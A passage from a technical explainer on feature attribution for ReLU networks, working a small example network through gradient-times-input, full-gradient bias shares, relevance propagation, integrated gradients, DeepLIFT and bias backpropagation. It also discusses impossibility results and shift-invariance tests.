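Step 3 has a gap. There are one-to-one maps from D + 1 real numbers to D real numbers, so counting parameters does not show that two sets must collide. For example, if a single input has a weight of 0.25 and an offset of 0.71, we can alternate their digits to get 0.2751, from which both numbers can be recovered. (A sigmoid can first squeeze numbers of any size into the range from 0 to 1.) If we use 0.2751 as the input's score, the attribution is region-constant, and it is complete because φ can unpack the digits and compute 0.25x + 0.71. With more inputs, we can pack the offset into the first score in the same way and leave the others as the gradient. Such scores would not be useful in practice, but the definitions allow them, so the proposition is false as stated.

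Adding the premise that S varies continuously with w and b repairs it. A tiny change in the parameters must then produce a tiny change in the scores. The digit trick violates this premise, since with the offset at 0.7100, raising the weight from 0.1999 to 0.2000 moves the packed score from 0.17919090 to 0.27010000.

Given continuity, step 3 follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a standard result in topology. By this theorem, every continuous map from the surface of a ball in D + 1 dimensions to D dimensions sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. Here the points are sets of parameters, and the opposite of (w, b) is (−w, −b). So some function w·x + b has the same attribution as its negative. Completeness would make the two functions equal throughout the region, which requires w and b to be all zero, but the surface of the ball does not include zero.

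### A shorter argument for sums

If completeness has its usual meaning, that the scores sum to the output, we need neither the counting nor the continuity. Suppose a fixed list of multipliers c plays the role of the gradient, so that feature i scores cᵢxᵢ. For the scores to sum to the output throughout a region, we need

c·x = w·x + b

for every x in it, or equivalently (c − w)·x = b. The right side is constant. The left side changes as x moves in some direction unless c = w, and then it is zero, so b must be zero too. The gradient is therefore the only region-constant multiplier that can add up, and it does so only where the offset is zero.

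In the region of the example network where both neurons are on, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5. The multipliers (1, 0.5) give the correct output in this region only when x₂ = 1. At (2, 1) they give 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is correct, and they are also correct at (3, 1). At (2, 1.5) they give 2.75, but the output is 4.

This argument applies to any single network with a nonzero offset in some region, but only to scores of the form cᵢxᵢ. The proof by Srinivas and Fleuret covers every recipe φ, but it compares different functions. Scores that are constant over a region are more limited than constant multipliers, because their sum is also constant and can match the output only where the output doesn't change.

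Neither argument rules out reporting the offset along with the gradient. The gradient and offset are both constant within each linear region, and adding the offset to the summed gradient-times-input attributions gives the exact output.

### Measuring from a baseline

Measuring the change from a baseline removes the constant in a linear model, so it might seem to help here. It does when the input x and the baseline x′ lie in the same region, because the offset cancels and f(x) − f(x′) = w·(x − x′). If they lie in different regions, with weights w and w′ and offsets b and b′, then

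f(x) − f(x′) = w·x − w′·x′ + (b − b′)

and the difference between the offsets remains. In the example network, the output is 2.5 at (2, 1) and −0.5 at (0, 0), a change of 3. The gradient-times-input scores at (2, 1) sum to 5, and the offsets of the two regions, −2.5 and −0.5, differ by −2.

Srinivas and Fleuret extend their proof to this case by looking for two functions whose attributions match in both regions but whose outputs change by different amounts. Neighbouring pieces of a ReLU network must meet at their shared boundary, so the parameters of different regions can constrain each other. We can easily avoid this constraint by choosing two regions that do not touch, keeping the function fixed around the baseline, and changing it only around x. The argument for a single region then applies again.

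The theorem holds because an input map has no constant term, while a network can have one even if its inputs don't interact. For example, ReLU(x − 10) has only one input. Above 10, it has risen by x − 10 from its value at zero, and no constant multiple of x equals x − 10 throughout that region. In slides for a talk, Srinivas (2019) instead attributed the theorem to saliency maps not being expressive enough to capture the complex non-linear interactions in a network.

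### Is region constancy worth wanting?

The impossibility matters only if we want both properties. Another reviewer of the paper was not convinced that region constancy is desirable, because it forces the explanation to jump at boundaries. These jumps are unavoidable, because a region-constant attribution without them would have the same value in neighboring regions, and so would be identical for every input.

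Region constancy may also be less useful in practice than it appears. It guarantees that two inputs in the same region have the same attribution, but in the credit-data network of Sudjianto and colleagues, most training examples were the only ones in their region, so the property would rarely give two applicants the same explanation.

The argument for region constancy is that scores should reflect how the network behaves near the input, and methods that are complete with a baseline can fail to do this. With a single input and a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score of x to be f(x) − f(0). The functions ReLU(x − 10) and ReLU(x − 5) − 5 both equal x − 10 for every x above 10, but at x = 20 their scores are 10 and 15 because they differ at the baseline. Functions that behave differently near the input can also get the same score. The functions x and 4x − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) both score 1 at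 x = 1, although their gradients there are 1 and −2.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise such examples in a theorem. It covers methods that are complete with a baseline and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on a game-theoretic rule for dividing payoffs, both qualify. For any model behaviour near x and any number as the score, a model class rich enough to include simple piecewise-linear functions contains a model with both. A user who sees only the score therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising the feature raises the output. The gradient, however, always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature in a small enough neighbourhood of x.

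The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in a class, but training might produce only well-behaved ones. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing. Local methods such as the gradient could beat them on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

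## The full-gradient decomposition: a share for every bias

The offset at an input is a single number, but it usually combines many biases. The full-gradient decomposition gives each bias its own share of it. A bias share is the bias multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. With b as the list of all the biases in a ReLU network, the decomposition is

f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b

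The first term is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, so the second term, the sum of the bias shares, equals the offset. The name comes from Srinivas and Fleuret, who call the gradient and the shares together "full-gradients" and a single share a "bias-gradient".

### Biases as extra inputs

The proof turns a network with biases into one without them. As in the argument about cones, we treat each bias as the weight on an extra input, u, that always equals 1, so a neuron with inputs a computes

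z = w·a + b·u

If every neuron gets its own extra input, no added constants remain. The network is then homogeneous of degree 1 in x and the extra inputs together, so the scores for all of them sum to the output:

f = Σ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ uₙ·∂f/∂uₙ

The score of an extra input is the share of its bias. The chain rule gives ∂f/∂uₙ = bₙ·∂f/∂zₙ and ∂f/∂bₙ = uₙ·∂f/∂zₙ. Since uₙ is 1, both uₙ·∂f/∂uₙ and bₙ·∂f/∂bₙ equal bₙ·∂f/∂zₙ.

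We can also see this by scaling the inputs and the biases together. The four-region example network has biases of −1, 1 and 0.5, and its output at (2, 1) is 2.5. If we double the input to (4, 2) and the biases to −2, 2 and 1, the output also doubles, to 2·4 − 4 + 1 = 5.

At (2, 1) the shares are the three contributions we found earlier, −2, −1 and 0.5, which sum to the offset of −2.5. The other regions have different shares:

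| Input | Gates of h₁, h₂ | Sum of input scores | Share of h₁'s bias | Share of h₂'s bias | Share of output bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 1 | 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| (0.5, 2) | 1, 0 | 5 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (−1, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Inside a linear region the bias shares are constant, because the derivative with respect to a bias depends on the input only through the gates. The points (2, 1) and (3, 1) have the same gates, so the shares are −2, −1 and 0.5 at both, while the input scores change from 2 and 3 to 3 and 3.

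The gradient and the shares are constant in each region and together recover the output exactly. In general, no input map has both properties. The gradient and the total offset also have them, but the shares show where in the network the offset comes from.

The shares take little extra computation, because the backward pass that gives the input gradient also gives the derivatives with respect to the biases. A convolutional filter adds the same bias at every position in the image, but Srinivas and Fleuret keep a separate share for each position, so a filter that covers a 100 by 100 grid has one bias and 10,000 shares. The shares vary with position because the derivative does, so they can be displayed as a picture.

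A bias's share equals the effect of deleting it only if no gate changes. If we delete the bias of h₁ at (2, 1), the output rises from 2.5 to 4.5, which matches the share of −2. At (0, 0.5), the same bias has a share of 0 because h₁ is off. But without the bias, h₁ would compute 0.5 and turn on, and the output would rise from 0 to 1. The share does not include the bias's effect of keeping the neuron off.

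### Relevance propagation with the biases included

The idea of scoring biases as inputs is older than the term "full-gradient decomposition". Two papers from 2016 used it to show that gradient times input is equivalent to layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. Relevance propagation starts by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to its value. Each neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each adds to its weighted sum, layer by layer down to the network's input.

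In the example network at (2, 1), the output of 2.5 consists of 4 from h₁, −2 from h₂ and 0.5 from the output bias, so these are their relevances. Both neurons have a value of 2. The neuron h₁ adds up 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from its bias, and h₂ adds up 2, −1 and 1. Dividing the relevances in these proportions gives

| Neuron | Value | Relevance | Passed to x₁ | Passed to x₂ | Passed to its bias |
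|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| h₂ | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The totals for x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 3, the same as their gradient-times-input scores, and the biases receive their full-gradient shares. The values match because a neuron's relevance divided by its value is the derivative of the output with respect to that neuron, here 2 for h₁ and −1 for h₂.

Shrikumar and colleagues proved that relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient times input for piecewise-linear activations, provided that the divisor at each neuron includes the bias. The divisor then equals the neuron's value, which cancels from one layer to the next. Relevance propagation normally adds a small constant to the divisor, because division becomes unstable when a neuron's value is close to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input gives the exact limit as this constant shrinks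 to zero, without any division.

In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) assume in a footnote, for simplicity, that a constant input neuron with activation 1 supplies the biases. Their appendix proves the equivalence by induction over the layers, for networks with ReLUs and max pooling. Their subject was noise in the data, and they argued that this form of relevance propagation treats every direction in the input as informative. In a small test on handwritten digits, its maps were crisp on clean images but got worse as they added noise.

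Neither paper used the bias scores. A NeurIPS reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper pointed to this earlier work and concluded that assigning importance to biases was not new, but that extending the idea to implicit biases was. The published paper credits Kindermans and colleagues and the 2017 DeepLIFT paper with observing that including biases can make gradient-based attributions complete, but notes that they did not build an attribution method on this observation.

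### Three versions in 2019

Three groups published a split of the output into an input part and a bias part in 2019, each for a different purpose.

Srinivas and Fleuret proposed the shares themselves as an explanation. They argued that input scores capture single pixels, while a neuron's share captures the group of pixels the neuron responds to. They also combined the shares into a picture called FullGrad. The NeurIPS reviewer who had raised the earlier work was unsure how useful the shares are without the picture. The reviewer noted that a list of every activation in the network would also account for the output but would not be a useful explanation, and placed the shares somewhere between such a list and an input map.

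Etmann and colleagues call the identity the "homogeneous decomposition" and use it to study adversarial robustness, the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Other researchers had noticed that networks with high robustness have gradients that look more like the image. In a linear classifier without an offset, where the sign of w·x decides the class, there is a simple reason. The distance to the boundary is

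|w·x| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This quantity also measures how well the image and the gradient line up, and Etmann and colleagues call it the alignment. With an offset b the distance becomes |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which can exceed the alignment by at most |b| / ‖w‖. If the sign of f decides the class in the example network, the distance at (2, 1) is 2.5/√10, or about 0.79, while the alignment is 5/√10, or about 1.58.

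For networks with several classes, they bound a linear estimate of the distance in the same way, using the difference between the offsets of two classes. The offset is an error term here, and only its total matters. When the error terms are small, the bound gives a reason to expect robust networks to have gradients that resemble the image.

Wang and colleagues wrote the offset as a sum over layers. To turn it into a map of the input, their algorithm passes each layer's part of the offset down through the network to the input features. They argued that the offset is more informative than it looks as a single number, because it results from the weights, biases and gates of the whole network.

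Chen, Saporta and colleagues find a similar identity in *Delving Deep into Interpreting Neural Nets with Piece-Wise Affine Representation*, where they recover the local coefficients and the constant of a convolutional network analytically. Ruiz and colleagues credit the identity to Srinivas and Fleuret and use it to separate the evidence for a class from the evidence against it. This takes two backward passes, both of which must include the derivatives with respect to the biases.

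### One decomposition for each layer

Srinivas and Fleuret wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the only exact representation of a network's output apart from the usual one in terms of weights and biases. But Grabska-Barwińska's decompositions, one for every layer, are exact too. If the activation share of a neuron is its activation multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it, then for any layer l

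f = (activation shares in layer l) + (bias shares in all layers above l)

Layer 0 is the input, where this is the full-gradient decomposition.

Moving up one layer changes the sum of the activation shares by exactly the bias shares of that layer. The extended example network from earlier, with k = ReLU(f − 3) and y = k + 1, shows this at (0.5, 2):

| Layer | Bias shares added | Sum of activation shares |
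|---|---|---|
| Inputs | – | 5 |
| h₁, h₂ | −2 | 3 |
| f | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| k | −3 | 0.5 |
| y | 1 | 1.5 |

Every row leads to the same output. Adding activation shares from different layers would count the same contributions more than once. The 3 in the second row, for example, already combines the 5 from the inputs with the bias share of −2.

In a network without biases, the activation shares in every layer sum to the output. Grabska-Barwińska checked this on ResNet-50 by gradually reducing its biases to zero while retraining it. For a picture of a gazelle, the shares in every layer of the bias-free version summed to its output of 20.2. In the original network, whose output was 18.3, the sums were far from the output and often negative.

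### Saturation

A common complaint about gradients is that they give an input no credit once the output has stopped responding to it, as with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Srinivas and Fleuret write it as a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1, and claim that the full-gradient decomposition handles this case, because at x = 2 it assigns 1 to the bias a and 0 to the bias b:

| x | Output | Score of x | Share of a | Share of b |
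|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The shares add up to the output without a baseline. Giving credit to a is also reasonable, since a sets the level at which the output stops rising.

However, the complaint was about x's score, which is still 0. The credit also shifts abruptly at x = 1. Just below that point, the shares of a and b cancel and x gets the entire output, while just above it a does. The decomposition makes the scores add up to the output in a saturated region, but we still need to compare with another input to find out how x affected the output.

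### Sensitivity to every parameter

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for attribution methods, in which replacing a network's parameters with random ones should change its attributions. Input gradients can fail this test, because biases affect them only through the gates. In the four-region network, raising the output bias from 0.5 to 100.5 would raise the output at (2, 1) to 102.5 but leave the scores there at 2 and 3.

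Srinivas and Fleuret claim that, for any parameter, the derivative of the full gradient with respect to it is zero if and only if the derivative of the output is zero. One direction follows from completeness, because for a fixed x the output is the gradient times x plus the bias shares. If the gradient and the shares don't change, neither does the output.

The other direction is false at a single input. For f = wx at x = 0, the output is 0 whatever w is, so its derivative with respect to w is zero. But the gradient of f with respect to x is w, so the full gradient changes with w. The same can happen at nonzero inputs. For f = w(x₁ − x₂) at (5, 5), changing w has no effect on the output but changes both components of the gradient with respect to the input.

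The claim becomes true for an ordinary ReLU network, with each parameter used only once, if we require the output to stay the same at every input in the region. A weight then has no effect only if the neuron it comes from is off or the output's derivative with respect to the neuron it feeds is zero. In either case, the weight does not affect the gradient or any share.

The sanity check tests only whether the attributions change when the output does, so it doesn't matter here that the converse fails. The check is easy to pass, because any method whose scores sum to the output passes for every parameter that changes the output, even a rule that assigns the whole output to the top-left pixel.

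### What depends on the wiring

Two networks that compute the same function near x have the same total offset there, f(x) − ∇f(x)·x, because they have the same output and gradient. Like a linear model's intercept, the offset also depends on where we set the zero of each input. If we measure the inputs of the four-region network from (1, 1), the point (2, 1) becomes (1, 0). The scores are then 1 and 0, and the offset is 1.5 instead of −2.5, although the output is still 2.5.

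Two networks compute the same function only if they also agree on inputs that never occur. A DNA sequence typically enters a network as four inputs per position, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. Suppose a neuron's weights for the letters A, C, G and T at one position are 4, 2, 2 and 0. We can subtract 2 from each weight and add 2 to the bias without changing the result for any real sequence, because exactly one of the four inputs is always 1. But the contribution of an A falls from 4 to 2, and the other 2 moves to the bias. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the average weight in this way so that the scores do not systematically overstate or understate some positions.

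The individual shares depend on much more than the function. These two networks both compute x + 1 for every x:

A: ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)
B: ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1

| x | Output | Score of x | Shares in A (first neuron, second neuron) | Share in B (output bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| −3 | −2 | −3 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The offset is 1 throughout. In A, the decomposition assigns it to the first neuron's bias above x = −1 and to the second neuron's bias below it, while in B it always assigns the offset to the output bias. The assignment in A switches at x = −1 even though the function is a straight line there.

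The shares therefore do not fully satisfy region constancy as Srinivas and Fleuret define it, which lets an attribution depend only on the weights and offset of a linear piece. The shares are constant only while the gates stay the same. The function x + 1 has a single piece, but the shares in A change within it, and A and B have different shares for the same weight and offset.

Shares can also be large when the offset is zero. Grabska-Barwińska notes that a ReLU network with biases can build the identity function, y = x, from a neuron with either a positive or a negative weight w:

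y = ReLU(wx + b)/w − b/w

where b is large enough to keep the neuron on. (The paper prints the last term with a plus sign, which would give x + 2b/w.) With w = 1 and b = 100, the two shares are 100 and −100, and with w = −1 they are −100 and 100. A large share therefore need not mean that the output depends heavily on that bias, because another bias may exist only to cancel it.

Activation shares have the same problem. At x = 3 the neuron's activation share is 103 with w = 1 and −97 with w = −1, although both networks output 3. Grabska-Barwińska suggests that this freedom in the sign of the weights explains why large image regions switch from positive to negative between layers of the original ResNet-50.

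Another NeurIPS reviewer asked Srinivas and Fleuret whether their method satisfies implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions, and assumed that it does not. Networks A and B confirm that the shares do not satisfy it. This seems unavoidable, because the shares describe the parts of a network, and A and B have different parts. The shares can show how a particular network produces its offset, but two networks with different shares may still behave the same way.

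Rescaling a ReLU neuron is one kind of rewiring that leaves the shares unchanged. If we multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, and divide its outgoing weights by c, the network computes the same function. The bias becomes c times as large and the derivative with respect to it becomes c times as small, so their product, the share, stays the same. For example, in the four-region network, we could replace h₁ by ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10) and its outgoing weight of 2 by 0.2. The bias would change from −1 to −10, but its share at (2, 1) would still be −2.

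## Moving the offset back onto the inputs

The bias shares account for the whole offset, but they are assigned to neurons. Several methods try to move the offset onto the inputs, to show which pixels or table columns mattered. The simplest way is to shift each input's zero point, since the offset depends on where it lies.

### Shifting the inputs

The four-region example network computes f = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1). If we add a constant mᵢ to each input xᵢ and replace each first-layer neuron's bias b with b − w·m, where w holds the neuron's weights, the neuron's output doesn't change. For m = (1, 1), the bias of h₁ goes from −1 to −3. The bias of h₂ stays at 1 because the two shifts cancel in x₁ − x₂.

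The input (2, 1) becomes (3, 2). The gates, the gradient and the output of 2.5 stay the same. The gradient-times-input scores change from 2 and 3 to 3 and 6, and the offset changes from −2.5 to −6.5.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues used this as a test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a copy with its biases adjusted to take pixel values from −1 to 0. The two networks have the same weights and the same accuracy, 98.3%. Their gradient maps were identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differed. Pixels with value 0 get zero attribution, and these are the black background in the original coding but the brightest ink in the shifted one.

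A suitable shift can produce almost any map. To give feature i a chosen score sᵢ, we solve (xᵢ + mᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ = sᵢ for the shift:

mᵢ = sᵢ / (∂f/∂xᵢ) − xᵢ

In the example network at (2, 1), a shift of (3, −1) gives scores of 5 and 0. The output is still 2.5 and the scores still sum to 5, but x₂ no longer gets any credit. Kindermans and colleagues used the formula to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible.

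This is a weaker objection to gradient times input when zero is a natural reference, as with dollars invested, than when zero is a convention, as with pixel brightness. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalizing the data to cancel the shift would let many methods pass their test, but they do not consider this a general solution because other transformations could still cause problems.

We can use the same freedom to remove the offset at a given input. A shift m changes the offset from b_x to b_x − w_x·m, so any shift with w_x·m = b_x makes it zero. At (2, 1), a shift of (−2.5, 0) gives scores of −0.5 and 3, and a shift of (0, −0.83) gives 2 and 0.5. Both pairs sum to the output of 2.5, but x₁ has a negative score in the first and accounts for most of the output in the second. No single shift removes the offset in every region, because the gradient is zero where both neurons are off,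 and the offset there remains 0.5 whatever the shift.

### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Baseline methods make the choice of zero explicit. Integrated gradients multiply each feature's change from the baseline by its average gradient along the line between the two points. In the example network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes through two regions. The neuron h₂ is on all the way, and h₁ turns on after a third of the distance. The gradient is therefore (−1, 1) for the first third and (1, 3) for the rest, and the scores are

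x₁: 2 · (⅓·(−1) + ⅔·1) = 0.67
x₂: 1 · (⅓·1 + ⅔·3) = 2.33

They sum to 3, which is f(x) − f(0) = 2.5 − (−0.5).

DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives the same scores in one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with each ReLU's gate replaced by its average slope between baseline and input. For h₁, the weighted sum rises from −1 to 2 and the activation from 0 to 2, so the slope is ⅔. For h₂ it is 1. The score of x₁ is 2·(2·⅔ − 1) = 0.67, and the score of x₂ is 2·⅔ + 1 = 2.33.

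Integrated gradients and the rescale rule always agree on a network with one hidden layer. Each weighted sum changes at a steady rate along the line, so the fraction of the line on which a neuron is on equals its average slope. The methods can disagree on deeper networks. If we add k = ReLU(f − 3) and y = k + 1 as before, y is 1.5 at (0.5, 2), which is 0.5 more than at (0, 0). Integrated gradients divide this 0.5 into 0.1 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, and the rescale rule divides it into 0.03 and 0.47.

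At (2, 1) the bias shares of h₁, h₂ and the output are −2, −1 and 0.5. The neuron h₁ is off at the baseline, so its whole share moves to the inputs. This makes the attribution to x₁ 1.33 lower than under gradient times input and the attribution to x₂ 0.67 lower, the same 2 to 1 ratio as their contributions to the weighted sum of h₁. The neuron h₂ is on at the baseline, so its share does not move to the inputs, and neither does that of the output bias. These two shares add up to −0.5, the output at the baseline.

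Unlike the offset, this leftover is the same for every input.

Unlike the gradient, integrated-gradients scores per unit of input can vary within a region. The points (2, 1) and (4, 1) lie in the same region, and the gradient is (1, 3) at both. Per unit of input, the scores are 0.33 and 2.33 at (2, 1), but 0.6 and 2.6 at (4, 1), because the line to (4, 1) spends a smaller fraction of its length in the region where h₁ is off.

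If we measure from (2, 2) instead of (0, 0), the scores at (2, 1) are 0 and −3, and the leftover is 5.5. With a black baseline, integrated gradients fail to highlight the body of a black object, and in tables a zero often has a meaning of its own. The review of gradient methods by Wang and colleagues describes several alternatives to the usual zero baseline, including blurred images, random pixels and the image farthest from the input. A method called expected gradients averages the scores over many baselines, so its leftover is the average output over them. Averaging over (0, 0) and (2, 2) gives scores of 0.33 and −0.33 and a leftover of 2.5. These scores sum to zero because the output at (2, 1) is also 2.5.

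Whether baseline methods pass the shift test depends on whether the baseline moves with the data. After the shift of (1, 1), a baseline left at (0, 0) corresponds to the old point (−1, −1). The scores become −0.6 and 3.6, so the score for x₁ changes sign, although the sum is still 3. If the baseline moves to (1, 1), the scores stay at 0.67 and 2.33.

Kindermans and colleagues found that integrated gradients with a zero baseline failed their test. A baseline filled with the smallest pixel value in the data passed when every pixel shifted equally, because the minimum shifted by the same amount. This baseline failed when they added a checkerboard pattern, because a single value cannot match a shift that differs between pixels.

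### Bias backpropagation

*Bias Also Matters*, by Wang and colleagues, introduces bias backpropagation, an algorithm that moves the whole offset to the inputs without a baseline. It leaves the gradient-times-input scores unchanged and computes a second set of input scores that sum to the offset. It works for networks with piecewise-linear activations.

In the terms of the full-gradient decomposition, the algorithm works like this:

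1. The output neuron holds its own bias.
2. Each neuron p divides the amount it holds, β(p), among the neurons that feed it. Neuron q receives the fraction α(p, q), and the fractions sum to 1.
3. Neuron q adds what it receives to its own bias share:

β(q) = (bias share of q) + Σₚ α(p, q)·β(p)

4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, layer by layer, down to the inputs, which have no biases and just collect what they receive.

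(As printed in the algorithm, step 3 adds the contribution of the whole layer to each neuron. The sums only come out right if each neuron adds its own share.)

Step 2 implies that the input scores sum to the offset. Since the fractions sum to 1, each layer passes on its full total, and the layer below adds its own bias shares. The total at any layer is therefore the sum of the bias shares from that layer up to the output. At the inputs, this is the sum of all the shares, which is the offset.

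The proof works for any fractions that sum to 1, so completeness does not tell us which ones to use. Wang and colleagues propose three options. Their first treats a bias as compensation. If a neuron's bias is negative, they reason, the positive contributions to its weighted sum must have been larger than desirable, so the largest positive contributions should receive most of the bias. If the bias is positive, the most negative contributions receive it. With a_q as the activation of neuron q and w_pq as its weight into p, the score and the fraction are

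s(p, q) = −sign(b_p) · w_pq · a_q

α(p, q) = exp(s(p, q)/T) / Σᵣ exp(s(p, r)/T)

where the sum covers only the neurons r whose product w_pr·a_r is not zero. Neurons with a zero product receive nothing. This is the softmax function, with a temperature T that controls how strongly it favours the largest score. Wang and colleagues set T to 1. The other two options base the fractions on the contributions to the weighted sum itself, without the idea of compensation.

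At (2, 1), the output neuron of the example network holds 0.5. Its bias is positive, and its inputs contribute 4 (from h₁) and −2 (from h₂), so the scores are −4 and 2. Nearly all of the 0.5 goes to h₂, and h₁ gets 0.001. The hidden neurons then divide what they hold between the inputs:

| Neuron | Own bias share | From the output | Total held | Fraction to x₁, x₂ | Passed to x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
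| h₁ | −2 | 0.001 | −1.999 | 0.731, 0.269 | −1.461, −0.538 |
| h₂ | −1 | 0.499 | −0.501 | 0.047, 0.953 | −0.024, −0.477 |

The inputs receive −1.48 and −1.02, which sum to the offset of −2.5. Adding these shares to the gradient-times-input scores of 2 and 3 gives 0.52 and 1.98, which sum to the output, 2.5.

The algorithm cannot move the offset at some inputs. At (−1, 0.5), both hidden neurons are off, so every product at the output neuron is zero and the softmax formula gives zero divided by zero. The output there is 0.5, which comes entirely from the output bias, and the algorithm cannot assign it to any input. The saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has the same problem at x = 2. Gradient times input gives every feature a score of zero in both cases, so an account of the biases would be especially useful.

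### Why a softmax?

The biases don't come from any input, so it is not obvious how to divide them fairly among the inputs. The best argument for dividing them at all is that a bias reaches the output only if its neuron is on, and an input that turned the neuron on is partly responsible for that.

This works well for h₁, which would be off at the zero input, because x₁ makes the larger contribution and receives most of the bias. It does not work well for h₂, which is on even when both inputs are zero. There, x₂ receives 95% of the amount assigned to h₂ even though it pushes the neuron towards off. A baseline method with its baseline at zero would leave the bias of h₂ out of the scores.

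The softmax does have a practical advantage over dividing in proportion to the contributions, because its fractions always lie between 0 and 1. The relevance-propagation rule in the paper by Kindermans and colleagues is proportional. It divides by the weighted sum without the bias, so it also distributes the biases among the inputs. At (2, 1) this rule gives −1.67 to x₁ and 4.17 to x₂, which also sum to 2.5. The inputs contribute 2 and −1 to h₂, and as x₁ and x₂ approach each other, the sum of these contributions approaches zero and the scores grow without limit.

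But nothing in the function that the network computes determines the softmax fractions. The table shows how the division of the same offset of −2.5 changes:

| Setting | Part for x₁ | Part for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input (2, 1), T = 1 | −1.48 | −1.02 |
| Very high T (even division) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Very low T (winner takes all) | −2 | −0.5 |
| T = 1, h₁ rescaled by 10 | −2.02 | −0.48 |
| T = 1, input (3, 1) | −1.77 | −0.73 |

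The fourth row rescales h₁ in the way that left the function and the bias shares unchanged. But the products in the softmax grow tenfold, so nearly all of h₁'s share goes to x₁. Changing the temperature would not fix this, because we can rescale each neuron separately. The last row is from the same region as the first but has different scores, so the scores also vary within a region, although the offset they divide is constant there.

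Bias backpropagation also fails the shift test. After the shift of (1, 1), it assigns −4.39 of the new −6.5 offset to x₁ and −2.11 to x₂. Adding gradient times input gives total scores of −1.39 and 3.89, compared with 0.52 and 1.98 before the shift. The scores still sum to the output, but the score for x₁ is now negative.

We can instead estimate each input's share from data. PatternAttribution, one of the methods that Kindermans and colleagues tested, gives each input of a neuron a fraction wᵢaᵢ of the neuron's relevance. The vector a comes from the covariance between the inputs and the neuron's output over the dataset, scaled so that the fractions sum to 1. The biases thus end up in the input scores, as in bias backpropagation. A constant shift does not change a covariance, and PatternAttribution was the only attribution method that passed all their shift tests, including the one with the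 cat. However, its scores depend on the dataset as well as the network, so the same network with the same input can get different scores if we estimate the covariance from other data.

### Evidence for bias backpropagation

Wang and colleagues tested their method mainly on images. They compared the top 10% of pixels in the bias maps with the gradient maps and counted the pixels that the gradient maps missed:

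| Dataset | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 59.4% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| STL-10 (small photographs) | 50.52% | 48.29% | 43.94% |

They take this as a sign that the biases carry information that complements the gradient. The percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because a random map would differ from the gradient map even more. If the gradient map also consists of its top 10% of pixels, a random selection would miss about 90% of them, so the bias maps on ImageNet overlap with the gradient maps about four times as much as chance would predict. The remaining differences could come from useful information or from the arbitrary parts of the softmax rule.

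Their example images support the first reading. For a photograph of a fireguard, the gradient showed only the shape of the guard, while the bias map also marked the fire. For a small bird, the bias map was stronger on the head and wings. When they left out the biases of the lower layers of VGG-11, an image classifier, option 1 mainly highlighted parts of the objects, such as a dog's head, and the other two options mainly highlighted contours. Wang and colleagues conclude that biases in the lower layers add noise and those in deeper layers reveal higher-level features. These are impressions from selected pictures, and a map can look sensible without being faithful to the network.

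The digit-flip test is more demanding because it changes the input and measures the effect on the network. It comes from the DeepLIFT paper. For an image of one digit, we compute attributions for its own class and for another digit, and erase the pixels whose scores most favour the original class. The result is the drop in the gap between the two classes' logits:

(f₁(x) − f₂(x)) − (f₁(x̂) − f₂(x̂))

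where f₁ and f₂ are the logits of the original and the target class and x̂ is the changed image. A larger drop means that the attribution found pixels that separate the classes. Wang and colleagues report that bias backpropagation is sensitive to the class and performs comparably to integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

This is the best evidence for the method, since scores unrelated to the classes would not do well. But it is limited to small images of digits, and part of the success may come from the rule that inputs with a zero product receive none of the offset. If the black background is coded as 0, all of the offset goes to the ink, which is where the digits differ.

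### Scoring the biases separately

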